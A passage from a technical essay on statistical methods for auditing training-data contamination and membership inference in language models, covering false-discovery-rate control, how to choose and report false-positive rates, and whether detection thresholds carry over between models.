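| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The other four candidates have p-values above 0.30. The last p-value within its limit is at rank 5, so the auditor flags five candidates, including the one at rank 3 that exceeds its own limit. The auditor can flag all five because a cutoff of 0.05 would flag at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 clean candidates on average, which is 10% of the five flags and matches the target.

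Now suppose the same five candidates belong to a pool of 100, and the other 95 have p-values of 0.08 or more. A cutoff of 0.05 would flag about five clean candidates by chance, so five flags are no evidence of contamination. The limit at rank 5 falls to 0.005, and the auditor flags nothing. An auditor who fixed the FPR at 5% would flag the same five in both pools.

Zhao and colleagues point out that all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If its items happen to score unusually low, every candidate's p-value will be too small. Their method adjusts the p-values for this. However, Bates and colleagues proved in 2023 that the Benjamini-Hochberg rule still controls the FDR with conformal p-values of this kind.

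### Listing the items a model trained on

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this procedure to training data in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*. One motivation is copyright litigation, where a rights holder needs a credible list of works. They cite a lawsuit in which Strike 3 Holdings accuses Meta of infringing its copyright in at least 2,396 films. Their null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the item, and they reject it only on strong evidence. The calibration set can consist of texts written after the model's training data was collected.

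The standard rule allows for all the candidates being clean, so it is too cautious when many are contaminated. The PTDI method therefore estimates the clean share and multiplies every p-value by it. If half of the candidates are clean, a p-value of 0.08 becomes 0.04. PTDI bases the estimate on the number of p-values close to 1, since contaminated items rarely score below almost all of the calibration items.

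In a test on Wikipedia articles with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and an FDR target of 5%, 4.9% of the texts on PTDI's lists were wrongly included, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method by Hu and colleagues. But PTDI's lists were short. At a target of 10%, they included between 0.5% and 5.9% of the training texts, depending on the model and the score. Controlling the FDR keeps the auditor from publishing a long list based on weak evidence, but it doesn't improve a weak detector.

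Controlling the FDR also limits the risk of making an accusation when nothing leaked. Every flag is then wrong, so the FDR equals the chance of flagging any item. With a 1% FDR target, an auditor has at most a 1% chance of flagging anything in a clean benchmark, whereas a 1% FPR per item makes at least one false flag almost certain if the benchmark is large.

However, this requires a large calibration set. With 1,000 candidates and a 1% target, the standard rule can flag a single item on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.00001, which takes at least 99,999 calibration items. With 999 calibration items, the rule flags nothing unless at least 100 candidates have small enough p-values.

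### Selecting items that are clean for every model

Someone who selects clean items is claiming that they are uncontaminated, so the burden of proof should be reversed. In *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026) assume that an item is contaminated and keep it only if there is strong evidence that it isn't. They calibrate on known training items and base each candidate's p-value on how many of those items score as low or lower. They then use the Benjamini-Hochberg rule to limit the contaminated share of the items they keep.

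The direction of the test matters most for items with weak evidence either way. PTDI leaves these items unflagged, so an auditor who removed only the flagged items would keep every contaminated item that PTDI missed. The reversed test discards items with weak evidence, so with a weak detector it keeps few items rather than many contaminated ones.

Liu, Zeng and Wei also want to compare several models on the same items, which must be clean for all of them. An obvious approach is to make a separate list for each model and keep the items that appear on any list, or only those that appear on every list. They tested both in a simulation with four models, each of which had a 30% chance of having trained on any given item, so that only about 24% of the items were clean for all four. The target was a contaminated share of 10%:

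| Selection rule | Contaminated share of kept items |
|---|---|
| Items on any model's list | 76.3% |
| Items on every model's list | 36.6% |
| JECS | 3.8% |

The first rule does no better than keeping everything. The second fails because the mistakes for the four models add up, while far fewer items are clean for all four than for any one.

Joint Envelope Conformal Selection (JECS), their own method, calculates an item's p-value for each model and uses the largest. If any model trained on the item, that model's p-value is unlikely to be small, so the largest is unlikely to be small either. But this is too cautious, because if all four models trained on an item and their p-values were independent, the chance of all four being 0.1 or less would be 0.0001, not 0.1.

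JECS corrects for this by using the items with large p-values, most of which are contaminated, to cautiously estimate how the largest p-values of contaminated items are distributed. It uses this estimate to rescale the p-values, usually downwards, and then applies a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg rule that also estimates the contaminated share of the candidates.

The correction can greatly increase the share of clean texts kept. Liu, Zeng and Wei fine-tuned 16 copies of Pythia-6.9B on different parts of a test set of arXiv papers and scored the texts with Min-K%++. At a 10% FDR target, the uncorrected method kept 9.4% of the texts that were clean for all 16 models, and JECS kept 44.7%. With the same base model and score on Wikipedia articles, however, JECS kept only 0.3%. The contaminated share of the kept texts averaged no more than the target in all these tests, even though the share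 of clean texts kept varied widely. The share of clean items kept at a fixed FDR is therefore the measure to report for this use.

The main difficulty is finding a calibration set that every audited model has trained on in full. About 100 items were enough in the experiments. Liu, Zeng and Wei suggest using the training sets that accompany public benchmarks, and note that OpenAI acknowledged mixing the MATH and GSM8K training sets into GPT-4's training data.

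But the known training items used for calibration must also resemble the leaked ones. If developers repeated the calibration items many times in training and a test question leaked only once, the leaked question could score lower than almost all of them and pass as clean. The experiments don't test this, because each model saw its calibration items and its contaminated items in the same fine-tuning run. The guarantee also holds only approximately, for large pools of candidates, and it doesn't cover paraphrases.

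Opoku and Banahene describe another 2026 method, by Zhang and colleagues, that combines several detectors to control the FDR among the items a filter keeps. They note that the method needs a detector score for each item, which someone auditing a closed model may not have.

### What each kind of promise requires

An auditor can fix the FPR with only a set of clean items that resemble the clean candidates. The verdict on an item then depends on its own score and the threshold. To control the FDR, the auditor also needs the scores of the whole pool, and the calibration items must come from the group the list should exclude. A list of contaminated items therefore requires clean calibration items, and a list of clean items requires calibration items from the training data.

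The FDR depends on the pool, so whether an item is flagged depends on the other items in the pool. In the example with ten candidates, the one at rank 6 has a p-value of 0.08 and is not flagged because its limit is 0.06. If the auditor added ten items that had obviously leaked, each with a p-value of 0.01, the same candidate would be at rank 16 of 20. Its limit would rise to 0.08 and the auditor would flag it, although the evidence about it hadn't changed. An auditor who controls the FDR should therefore choose the pool before seeing any scores.

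The guarantee also applies to the list as a whole, not to each item. A list of 100 items with an FDR of 10% may contain ten wrong ones, and these are more likely to be near the cutoff than at the top. That may be acceptable in a cleaned benchmark, where ten contaminated items out of 100 change the score only slightly, but it is harder to accept in a lawsuit, where each item is a separate accusation.

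## Choosing, estimating and reporting the false-positive rate

An auditor who fixes the false-positive rate still has to choose its value. If the auditor can estimate the prevalence of contamination and how much harm each kind of error does, those estimates determine the best FPR for a given detector. Most papers instead report the TPR at a round FPR such as 5%, 1% or 0.1%, and some use too few clean items to measure that rate.

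### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

In terms of the prevalence π, the cost F of a false positive and the cost M of a miss, Hand's loss formula for the expected cost per item is

π × M × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × F × FPR.

Suppose the auditor lowers the threshold slightly, so that the FPR rises by a small amount d. If the ROC curve has slope s at that point, the TPR rises by s × d. The extra false positives cost (1 − π) × F × d, and the extra catches save π × M × s × d. Lowering the threshold pays as long as the savings are larger. On a curve that gets less steep as the FPR rises, the expected cost is therefore lowest where

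s = (1 − π) × F / (π × M).

For detector A, the slope at threshold z is exp(1.190z − 0.708), which is the likelihood ratio of an item with that score. If 5% of the items are contaminated and both errors cost the same, the best slope is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Detector A reaches it at a threshold of 3.07, where its FPR is about 0.1% and its TPR about 3%. Other assumptions give very different answers for the same detector:

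| Prevalence | Cost of errors | Best slope | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 28% | 72% |
| 50% | False positive 9 times as costly | 9 | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| 5% | Miss 9 times as costly | 2.1 | 11% | 49% |
| 5% | Equal | 19 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 5% | False positive 9 times as costly | 171 | below 0.0001% | 0.01% |

The best threshold is therefore much looser for a test set with equal numbers of contaminated and clean items than for a benchmark with few contaminated items. If an auditor applied the best threshold for the balanced set to 1,000 items, 50 of them contaminated, Detector A would make 276 errors, 262 of them false positives. At the best threshold for this benchmark, it would make 49.5 errors, barely fewer than the 50 it would make by flagging nothing.

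By this standard, an FPR of 1% isn't always strict. At 5% prevalence, it is the best choice for detector A only if a miss is about 2.4 times as bad as a false positive. The best rate also depends on the detector. If the two errors are equally bad and prevalence is 5%, detector C does best at an FPR of 0.3%, where it catches 34% of contaminated items. Under the same conditions, an auditor using detector B should flag nothing, because its TPR is never more than 2.9 times its FPR.

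Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested CDD, a detector that samples 50 answers from a model and measures how many are almost identical to the model's most likely answer. Sela fine-tuned small models on benchmark items and chose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is the TPR minus the FPR. The index peaks where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, so this threshold suits cases where false positives and false negatives are equally harmful and half the items are contaminated. Sela's main test had that same even split, with 100 contaminated and 100 clean GSM8K problems.

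Sela chose the threshold on the test items to give CDD every advantage. That is reasonable for a negative result, and CDD's accuracy still exceeded 55% in only 7 of 27 settings. But the same procedure overstates the accuracy of any detector that seems to work. With 100 contaminated and 100 uncontaminated items, random scores would reach an accuracy of about 54% on average if the researcher picked the best threshold afterwards, which is close to the 55% that Sela counts as better than chance.

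### The rates that papers report

Few papers base their FPR on the consequences of errors. Carlini and colleagues suggested 0.1% or 0.001%, and described rates between 3% and 40% as too high to be practically meaningful. Shi and colleagues cited them when introducing TPR at 5% FPR as a measure for pretraining data detectors, but didn't explain why they chose 5%, which is within the range Carlini and colleagues had rejected. Three years later, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported TPR at the same FPR, "following prior work".

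Even at a 5% FPR, some detectors rank differently by TPR than by AUC. Ke and colleagues compared eight detectors on WikiMIA, Shi and colleagues' test set of old and recent Wikipedia articles. On the original texts, zlib ranked fifth by average AUC but second by TPR at 5% FPR. Their own detector, which adjusts a text's loss for how uncertain the model was at each token, ranked first on both.

Other papers use 1%. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) cites Carlini and colleagues for the measure and gives the results in an appendix. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the TPR at 1% FPR for an attack on image classifiers. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) justifies a low rate on the grounds that false alarms about authentic media harm a platform that moderates content. *WaveDetect* (2026), a detector of machine-written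 text, uses 0.1% and refers to fraud detection, medical diagnosis and biometrics. These are good reasons to keep the FPR low, but they support 0.5% or 2% as well as 1%.

Medical researchers more often choose the FPR according to how the test will be used. Meisner, Carone and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, explain that a screening test needs a very low FPR, while a diagnostic test for a fatal disease may have a slightly higher one if its TPR is very high. A benchmark auditor can do the same. If the auditor would accuse a developer over one flagged item among 1,000, keeping the chance of a false accusation to 1% requires an FPR of about 0.001% per item, as calculated earlier. If the auditor only wants to drop suspicious items, an FPR of 5% may be low enough.

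Some studies compare detectors without using a common FPR. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, call a low FPR crucial because it makes wrongful accusations unlikely, but they report each black-box detector only at its own fixed cutoff. One of these detectors, DE-COP, asks the model to pick the true passage from a list that includes three paraphrases. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passages from scientific papers, it flagged 92% of the older passages, which the researchers assumed to be training data, and 82% of the recent ones. A completion test flagged no passages from either group. Comparing the TPRs of 92% and 0% reveals little about which detector is better, because the FPRs of 82% and 0% are so far apart.

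In this test, DE-COP only answers yes or no, so it has a single operating point. Its AUC of 0.548 follows directly from its TPR and FPR and adds no information to them. It also has no threshold to tighten in order to lower the FPR.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) takes its cutoffs from the papers that introduced each method. For a statistical test on whole datasets, it counts a p-value below 0.1 as a detection, which corresponds to a nominal FPR of 10%. For CoDeC, it requires a score above 0.8 for a detection and treats scores between 0.6 and 0.8 as inconclusive. An inconclusive range is sensible, but readers can't tell from a score cutoff alone how often a clean dataset would exceed it.

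### How many clean items a low rate requires

With n clean items, the measured FPR can only change in steps of 1/n. For example, participants in a 2025 challenge run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to work out which soybean gene records several models had trained on. De Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, had complete labels for one of the models, with 13 training records and 103 others. Each false positive therefore changed the FPR by 0.97 percentage points, and each correct identification changed the TPR by 7.7 points.

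At an FPR of at most 1%, which allowed one false positive, de Carvalho Bertoli's attack identified 6 of the 13 training records and a simplified version of LiRA identified 12. At an FPR of at most 3%, which allowed three, both identified all 13. Allowing two more false positives raised the first attack's TPR from 46% to 100% and removed the difference between the attacks.

On a model trained with a small amount of privacy-protecting noise, the first attack identified 4 of the 13 at the 1% FPR limit, and the simplified LiRA identified none. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 13 is 9% to 61%, so De Carvalho Bertoli treats the result as evidence that some information leaked, not as a precise estimate. The FPR is also uncertain, since one false positive in 103 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%.

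A result of zero false positives also has a margin of error. If the true FPR is f, the chance that n independent clean items produce no false positive is (1 − f)ⁿ. An auditor can rule out f with 95% confidence once this chance falls below 5%, which requires about 3/f clean items. For the 60 clean problems that Anand used, the limit is 4.9%. (The figure of about 6% given earlier comes from a two-sided interval, which is more cautious.) The table shows how quickly the requirement grows:

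| FPR | Clean items for one expected false positive | Clean items to show a lower FPR, if none is flagged | Clean items for ten expected false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 59 | 200 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | about 300,000 | 1,000,000 |

The third column gives the best case, in which no clean item is flagged. If one is flagged, showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 items instead of 2,995. AIME has 30 new problems a year, so collecting 3,000 would take a century. A claim about an FPR of 0.1% on competition mathematics therefore has to rely on clean items from other sources, which may differ from the benchmark.

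Even large image datasets are too small to measure the lowest FPRs. Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA on 25,000 unseen CIFAR images, so an FPR of 0.001% corresponds to a quarter of an image. *Membership Inference Attacks Fueled by Few-Short Learning to Detect Privacy Leakage* (Jiménez-López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) points out that the TPR at that rate is the TPR with no false positives. Zero false positives in 25,000 images is compatible with a true FPR of up to 0.012%, twelve times the stated rate.

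Rounding can also affect results at such rates. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports that its attack had a higher TPR at 0.01% FPR when the number of unseen examples increased from 25,000 to 55,000, and attributes this to the larger set allowing five false positives instead of two. But a larger set also contains more unseen examples with high scores, so a larger allowance shouldn't help by itself. Rounding explains part of the gain, since two in 25,000 is 0.008% and five in 55,000 is 0.009%. The added examples may also have been easier to recognise as unseen, which would fit the paper's finding that the TPR with no false positives stayed about the same.

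Ten false positives in 1,000 clean items give a measured FPR of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The uncertainty is about the same if the auditor used those 1,000 items to set the threshold. This uncertainty also affects the TPR, because a threshold that is slightly too low catches more contaminated items. Detector A has a TPR of 12.8% at 1% FPR, but across that FPR interval its TPR would range from 8% to 18%. For detector C, the range is 36% to 46%.

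Published results vary about as much as these calculations suggest. In *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, the TPRs for 128-word WikiMIA texts are all multiples of about 0.72 percentage points, which implies only 139 contaminated texts. Min-K%++ detected between 1.4% and 25.2% of them at 1% FPR, depending on the model. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the six models. But if there were about as many clean texts as contaminated ones, the one or two highest-scoring clean texts determined each threshold.

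*Pandora's White-Box* (2024) shows the same problem with 2,000 texts of each kind, and also why a low FPR can be worth measuring despite the noise. It reports 95% intervals for several detectors on Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. These are the results for the best two, one based on logistic regression and the other on a neural network:

| Measure | Logistic regression | Neural network |
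|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.786 ± 0.012 | 0.777 ± 0.013 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 33.5% ± 3.7 | 32.5% ± 2.6 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 12.6% ± 6.0 | 24.3% ± 3.0 |
| TPR at 0.5% FPR | 5.5% ± 3.8 | 22.0% ± 4.6 |

For logistic regression, the margin of error is 1.5% of the AUC but about 70% of the TPR at 0.5% FPR. Even so, the neural network's TPR at 0.5% FPR is four times that of logistic regression, and the intervals are far apart. Neither the AUC nor the TPR at the conventional 5% FPR separates the two detectors.

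These intervals come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the original data with repetition and recalculates the measure each time. The bootstrap can understate uncertainty when the measured TPR is near 0% or 100%. A third detector in the comparison caught nothing at 0.5% FPR, and its interval is 0 ± 0, because resampling rarely if ever produces a catch when the original data have none near the threshold. Even at a fixed threshold, zero catches in 2,000 texts are compatible with a true TPR of up to 0.15%. An exact binomial interval would not shrink to zero width in this case.

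Both kinds of interval are too narrow if the items aren't independent. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026), which includes a membership inference test, handles this by resampling whole patient cases, which keeps image slices from the same case together. A benchmark auditor can do the same with questions about one reading passage, or with results from several models on one problem. Resampling this way wouldn't widen Anand's pooled interval of 0 to 0.9% for exact match, because there were no false positives to resample. The figure for 60 items is therefore safer.

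### Log-scale curves, partial areas and logarithmic ratios

Reporting the TPR at a single FPR leaves out the rest of the ROC curve, and readers may need the TPR at a different FPR. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the full curve on logarithmic axes, which solves this problem. On these axes, the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as the range from 10% to 100%.

However, the plot gives the most space to the least reliable points. With 1,000 clean items, the stretch from 0.1% to 1% depends on ten of them. A logarithmic axis also cannot show zero, so *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* leaves out points with an FPR or TPR of zero. The points with an FPR of zero are the most interesting ones for a detector that catches many items without a false positive. An author can solve both problems by marking where the curve depends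 on fewer than ten clean items and stating the TPR at zero false positives in the text.

Partial AUC is the area under the curve up to a chosen FPR. Meisner and colleagues note that this area is often close to 0 when the FPR range is narrow, but dividing it by the width of the range gives the mean TPR over that range. The three detectors have the same full AUC, but for FPRs from 0 to 5% their mean TPR is 0.47 for C, 0.21 for A and 0.03 for B, compared with 0.025 for random scores. Partial AUC is also less noisy than the TPR at 1% FPR, because with 1,000 clean items it uses the 50 highest clean scores.

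But partial AUC has a smaller version of the full AUC's problem. Half of its weight falls on FPRs between 2.5% and 5%, and the range up to 0.1% contributes at most 0.02 to the mean. An auditor who needs an FPR of 0.1% should look at the curve there, and should also tune any detector settings for that rate. Meisner and colleagues illustrated the benefit of such tuning by combining three simulated biomarkers in three ways. At an FPR of 20%, the combination that maximized the AUC had a TPR of 24%, and the one that maximized the TPR at that rate had 34%. Ordinary logistic regression had 18%, less than the 20% that random flagging would achieve. They constructed the data to make the point, so the gaps may be unusually large.

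Jiménez-López and colleagues have a more basic objection to fixed rates, which is that "low" means something different on every test set. An FPR of 0.1% allows 25 false positives on CIFAR and none on their own tests, which have 15 unseen examples each. They propose to replace the TPR with

log(caught training examples + 1) / log(all training examples + 1).

They report this ratio at zero false positives and at ⌈ln n⌉ false positives, where n is the size of the test set.

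The logarithmic ratio makes large differences look small. On CIFAR-10, LiRA caught 550 of 25,000 training images without a false positive, while an earlier attack caught 25. Their ratios are 0.62 and 0.32, so a 22-fold difference looks twofold. The allowance for false positives also isn't comparable across test sets. It is 11 of 25,000 unseen images (0.04%) on CIFAR-10, but 4 of 15 (27%) on the small tests.

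Their criterion for a "severe" leak is also too easy to meet, because it requires only one correctly identified training example with no false positives. If a test set has equal numbers of training and non-training examples, random scores would meet this criterion half the time, because the highest score is equally likely to belong to either group. Their complaint that percentages hide very different numbers of errors is still fair, and authors can address it by reporting the counts next to the rates.

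### What happens when researchers select detectors by each measure

Škvára and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure costs in practice. They used four common anomaly detectors with various settings on datasets derived from 36 public ones. For each dataset, they selected the best detector and settings by one measure and calculated how far the choice fell short of the best possible value on another. These are the average shortfalls, as a share of the best value, when the training data contained no anomalies and when 5% of it did:

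| Measure used for selection | Loss in TPR at 1% FPR, clean data | Loss in TPR at 5% FPR, clean data | Loss in TPR at 1% FPR, 5% anomalies | Loss in TPR at 5% FPR, 5% anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 2.4% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Partial AUC up to 5% FPR | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 4.5% | none | 4.6% | none |
| TPR at 1% FPR | none | 2.2% | none | 3.7% |

Partial AUC was the safest choice for a user who wanted a low FPR but didn't know exactly which one. On clean data, selecting by the TPR at 5% FPR was worse than selecting by AUC if the user then worked at 1% FPR. The average loss on clean data, across all the measures in the study, was 2.4% for partial AUC, 3.5% for AUC and 4.3% for the TPR at 5% FPR. With 5% anomalies, the TPR at 5% FPR had a lower average loss than AUC, but partial AUC still had the lowest.

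On a typical dataset, the ranking by TPR at 1% FPR had a correlation of 0.67 with the ranking by TPR at 5% FPR, barely higher than its correlation of 0.65 with the ranking by AUC. Its correlation with the ranking by partial AUC was 0.82. For a reader who needs the TPR at 1% FPR, a paper that reports it only at 5% is therefore not much more useful than one that reports only the AUC.

However, these results are weak evidence for abandoning the AUC. The losses are small, and when Škvára and colleagues averaged each detector's rank over all datasets, the order of the four hardly changed between AUC and the low-FPR measures. They conclude that detectors with a high AUC that are nevertheless useless seem to be rare, though they can't rule them out. They also selected the detectors on the test data to isolate the effect of the measure. A user who selects on one small sample and works on another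 would suffer more from noisy measures, which makes partial AUC more attractive than the TPR at a single rate. None of the datasets involved language models, for which *Pandora's White-Box* found a much larger gap between detectors with similar AUCs.

Škvára and colleagues found a bigger problem when the anomalies used for selection differed from those the user would meet. On a dataset of heart recordings, one setting of a detector had an AUC of 0.87 for one class of anomalies and 0.02 for another, while a different setting had 0.74 and 0.99. Contaminated items also differ, for example in how often they appear in the training data. In one of Sela's experiments, a detector based on the loss had an accuracy of 75% when the fine-tuning data contained each GSM8K problem once and 100% when it contained each five times. CDD's accuracy rose from 50% with one copy to 92% with ten. A low FPR or a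 high AUC does not make up for testing on contaminated items that are much easier to detect than real leaks.

### What a report should state

A useful report gives the AUC, for comparison with other work, and the TPR at two or more named FPRs, including the one the author recommends for the intended use. It also gives the number of clean and contaminated items, their sources, and how often the contaminated ones occurred in training. Readers can use these counts to check whether the data support the stated rates.

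The report should also explain how the author set the threshold. As *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) notes, a threshold that exceeds 99% of the scores in the clean population has an FPR of 1%. The author has only a sample of that population, however, and *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* handles this well. It sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of a separate calibration set of unseen examples and calls the result a nominal 1% FPR, because the rate on other data may differ. Many papers instead find the threshold on the test set. That describes the ROC curve correctly, but a user without labels can't set a threshold this way. Škvára and colleagues recommend interpolating between measured points to get the TPR at an exact rate. With few clean items, it is clearer to report the nearest rate that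 the data allow, such as one false positive in 103.

Suppose the author of detector C tests it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 contaminated items, with thresholds from a separate calibration set, and the results match its true rates. The AUC is 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 0.82. The rest of the report could look like this, with the precision for an assumed prevalence of 5%:

| Nominal FPR | Clean items flagged | 95% interval for the FPR | Contaminated items flagged | Precision at 5% prevalence |
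|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 of 1,000 | 0.003% to 0.6% | 273 of 1,000 | 93% (72% to nearly 100%) |
| 1% | 10 of 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 412 of 1,000 | 68% (54% to 82%) |
| 5% | 50 of 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.5% | 547 of 1,000 | 37% (31% to 44%) |

The precision ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the FPR. At the strictest threshold, anywhere from almost none to more than a quarter of the flags could be wrong, and only testing more clean items would narrow that range. The assumed prevalence should appear next to the precision, because at 1% prevalence the precision in the middle row would fall from 68% to 29%.

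## Whether a threshold keeps its false-positive rate on another model

If 1% of the items in a calibration set score above a threshold, the threshold has a nominal FPR of 1%, which is the rate the auditor aims for. The achieved FPR is the share of clean items that the threshold flags in the audit itself. Someone who audits a closed model can't measure the achieved rate, because that requires knowing which items are clean. Part of the gap between the two rates is sampling error, which shrinks as the calibration set grows. The rest comes from differences between the calibration items and the audited items, or between the models that produced their scores, and a larger calibration set doesn't reduce it.

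### The rate aimed for and the rate achieved

Suppose an auditor sets detector C's threshold at 2.326 on one model, for a nominal FPR of 1%, and then audits a newer model on which every score is 1.2 times as large. The order of the items hasn't changed, so the AUC and the TPR at 1% FPR are the same as before. But the old threshold now flags 2.6% of clean items, and at 5% prevalence the precision falls from 68% to 49%. The FPR rises by a larger factor at stricter thresholds, from a nominal 0.1% to 0.5% and from a nominal 0.001% to 0.019%.

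Reading the TPR off the test set's own ROC curve, as many papers do, hides this problem. It assumes the user already knows the right threshold, which the researcher could find only from the test labels. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, write that in every earlier malware study they knew of, the researchers either made this mistake or didn't explain how they chose the threshold. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues instead chose thresholds on validation data and applied them to two large collections of test files. For some detectors, the TPR differed by more than 30%, in relative terms, from the value on the test set's own curve. They don't object to publishing the whole curve, since it correctly shows how well a detector ranks files.

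To compare detectors that miss their target by different amounts, Nguyen and colleagues subtract a penalty from the TPR:

penalised score = TPR − max(achieved FPR − target FPR, 0) / target FPR.

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 90% and an achieved FPR of 0.11%. If its target FPR is 0.1%, it exceeds the target by a tenth of the target, so its score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If its target is 0.01%, it exceeds the target by ten times the target, so its score is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. Flagging nothing scores 0, and a detector whose achieved FPR is at least twice its target can't score higher than that, whatever its TPR.

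One of their detectors, a set of decision trees, had a target false-positive rate of 0.1% but reached 0.149% on the test files. Its TPR was 52.6% and its penalised score was 0.03. A version that adjusted each file's score for the model's uncertainty had a false-positive rate of 0.097%, a TPR of 53.4% and a penalised score of 0.53. The two detectors look almost equal if compared by TPR alone. The size of the penalty is a choice, however. The formula treats exceeding the target by a tenth of its value the same as losing 10 percentage points of TPR, and an accuser who has promised a strict limit might consider exceeding it worse.

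### Thresholds taken from other models

An auditor without labelled items for the audited model may have them for other models. Jebreel and Sánchez tested how well thresholds carry over between their 256 image classifiers. They treated each model in turn as the target and used the median of the thresholds that suited the other 255. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with the full version of LiRA and a nominal FPR of 0.001%, with standard deviations across models:

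| Training | Achieved FPR | TPR | Precision at 10% prevalence | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.002% ± 0.003 | 3.99% | 99% | 95% |
| Less overfitting | 0.033% ± 0.466 | 0.22% | 91% | 67% |
| Less overfitting and transfer learning | 0.017% ± 0.045 | 0.08% | 71% | 49% |

When the researchers instead set each threshold on the target model's own labelled scores, the FPR was 0% and the precision 100% in all three cases. Thresholds set on another model worked well for the overfitted models, because those models give training images much higher scores than unseen ones. In the other models, the two groups' scores overlap, and the highest scores for unseen images vary more from model to model.

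In the second row, the standard deviation is 14 times the mean, so a few models must account for most of the false positives. For example, one model with an FPR of about 7.5% and 255 models with 0.004% would produce this mean and standard deviation. An auditor could not tell whether the audited model was the one with the high FPR. The precision figures understate this risk because they average the precision of each model, so one very bad model hardly affects them. If we pool the flags from all the models, the mean TPR and FPR imply a precision of 43% at 10% prevalence and 6% at 1%.

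With a threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA's actual rate on the less overfitted models was 0.189%, with a standard deviation of 0.871 percentage points. For the variant that assumes the same spread for every image, the actual rate was 0.103%, with a standard deviation of 0.032 percentage points, and it identified more of the training images (3.5% instead of 2.8%). This variant estimates fewer quantities, which probably makes its scores more comparable between models.

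Even when the false-positive rate stays the same, the flagged items can change. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the experiment 12 times with different random seeds. At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%, only 15% of the images that the attack identified in at least one repetition appeared in all 12. The items flagged for one version of a model are therefore a poor predictor of those flagged for the next, even if both versions were trained on the same data.

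These models all had the same design and drew their data from the same collection, which made conditions favourable for reusing a threshold. Language models from different companies differ much more. The best evidence on whether thresholds carry over between them is Lau and colleagues' comparison of 11 open models, in which thresholds set on ten models kept the false-positive rates of LCS and CoDeC close to the 5% target on the eleventh. But most of LCS's errors involved a single dataset, so its average rate did not reflect its rate on that dataset.

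Research on watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify a model's output, shows how much a threshold's FPR can depend on the source of the clean text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports tests of a threshold set for a 1% FPR on text from an unwatermarked version of the open model OLMoE. The threshold flagged 0.9% of new text from the same source, but 4.7% of human text, 4.1% of text from another model family and 4.5% of text from a fine-tuned version of the model. The researchers then found the 1% threshold for each of the four sources and used the highest, which kept every source close to 1% and only slightly reduced detection. A contamination auditor could do the same with several groups of clean items, but this would help only if the benchmark's clean items resembled at least one of the groups.

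### Clean items that differ from the benchmark

An auditor can set the threshold on the audited model itself, using items that are certain to be clean, usually because they were written after the model's training data was collected. But these items may not be comparable to the benchmark items. Suppose clean benchmark items have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and newer clean items have the same spread but score 0.5 lower on average because the model is less familiar with their subjects. A threshold of 1.826 would flag 1% of the newer items but 3.4% of the clean benchmark items. If the auditor tested the benchmark against the newer items, a detector that cannot detect contamination would appear to have an AUC of 0.64 and a TPR of 3.4% at 1% FPR.

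Published test sets have this flaw in a much more serious form. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* with "blind" classifiers, which use only the text and never query a model. On WikiMIA, a classifier that only checks whether the latest date in a text is before 2023 has a TPR of 52.3% at 5% FPR, compared with 43.2% for the best published detector. A classifier based on which words occur in the text reaches 94.7%.

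The blind classifiers beat the best published results on all eight test sets in the study. These are six of them:

| Test set | Measure | Best published detector | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia articles) | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (passages from books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg (out-of-copyright books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
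| Research papers, all earlier ones against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

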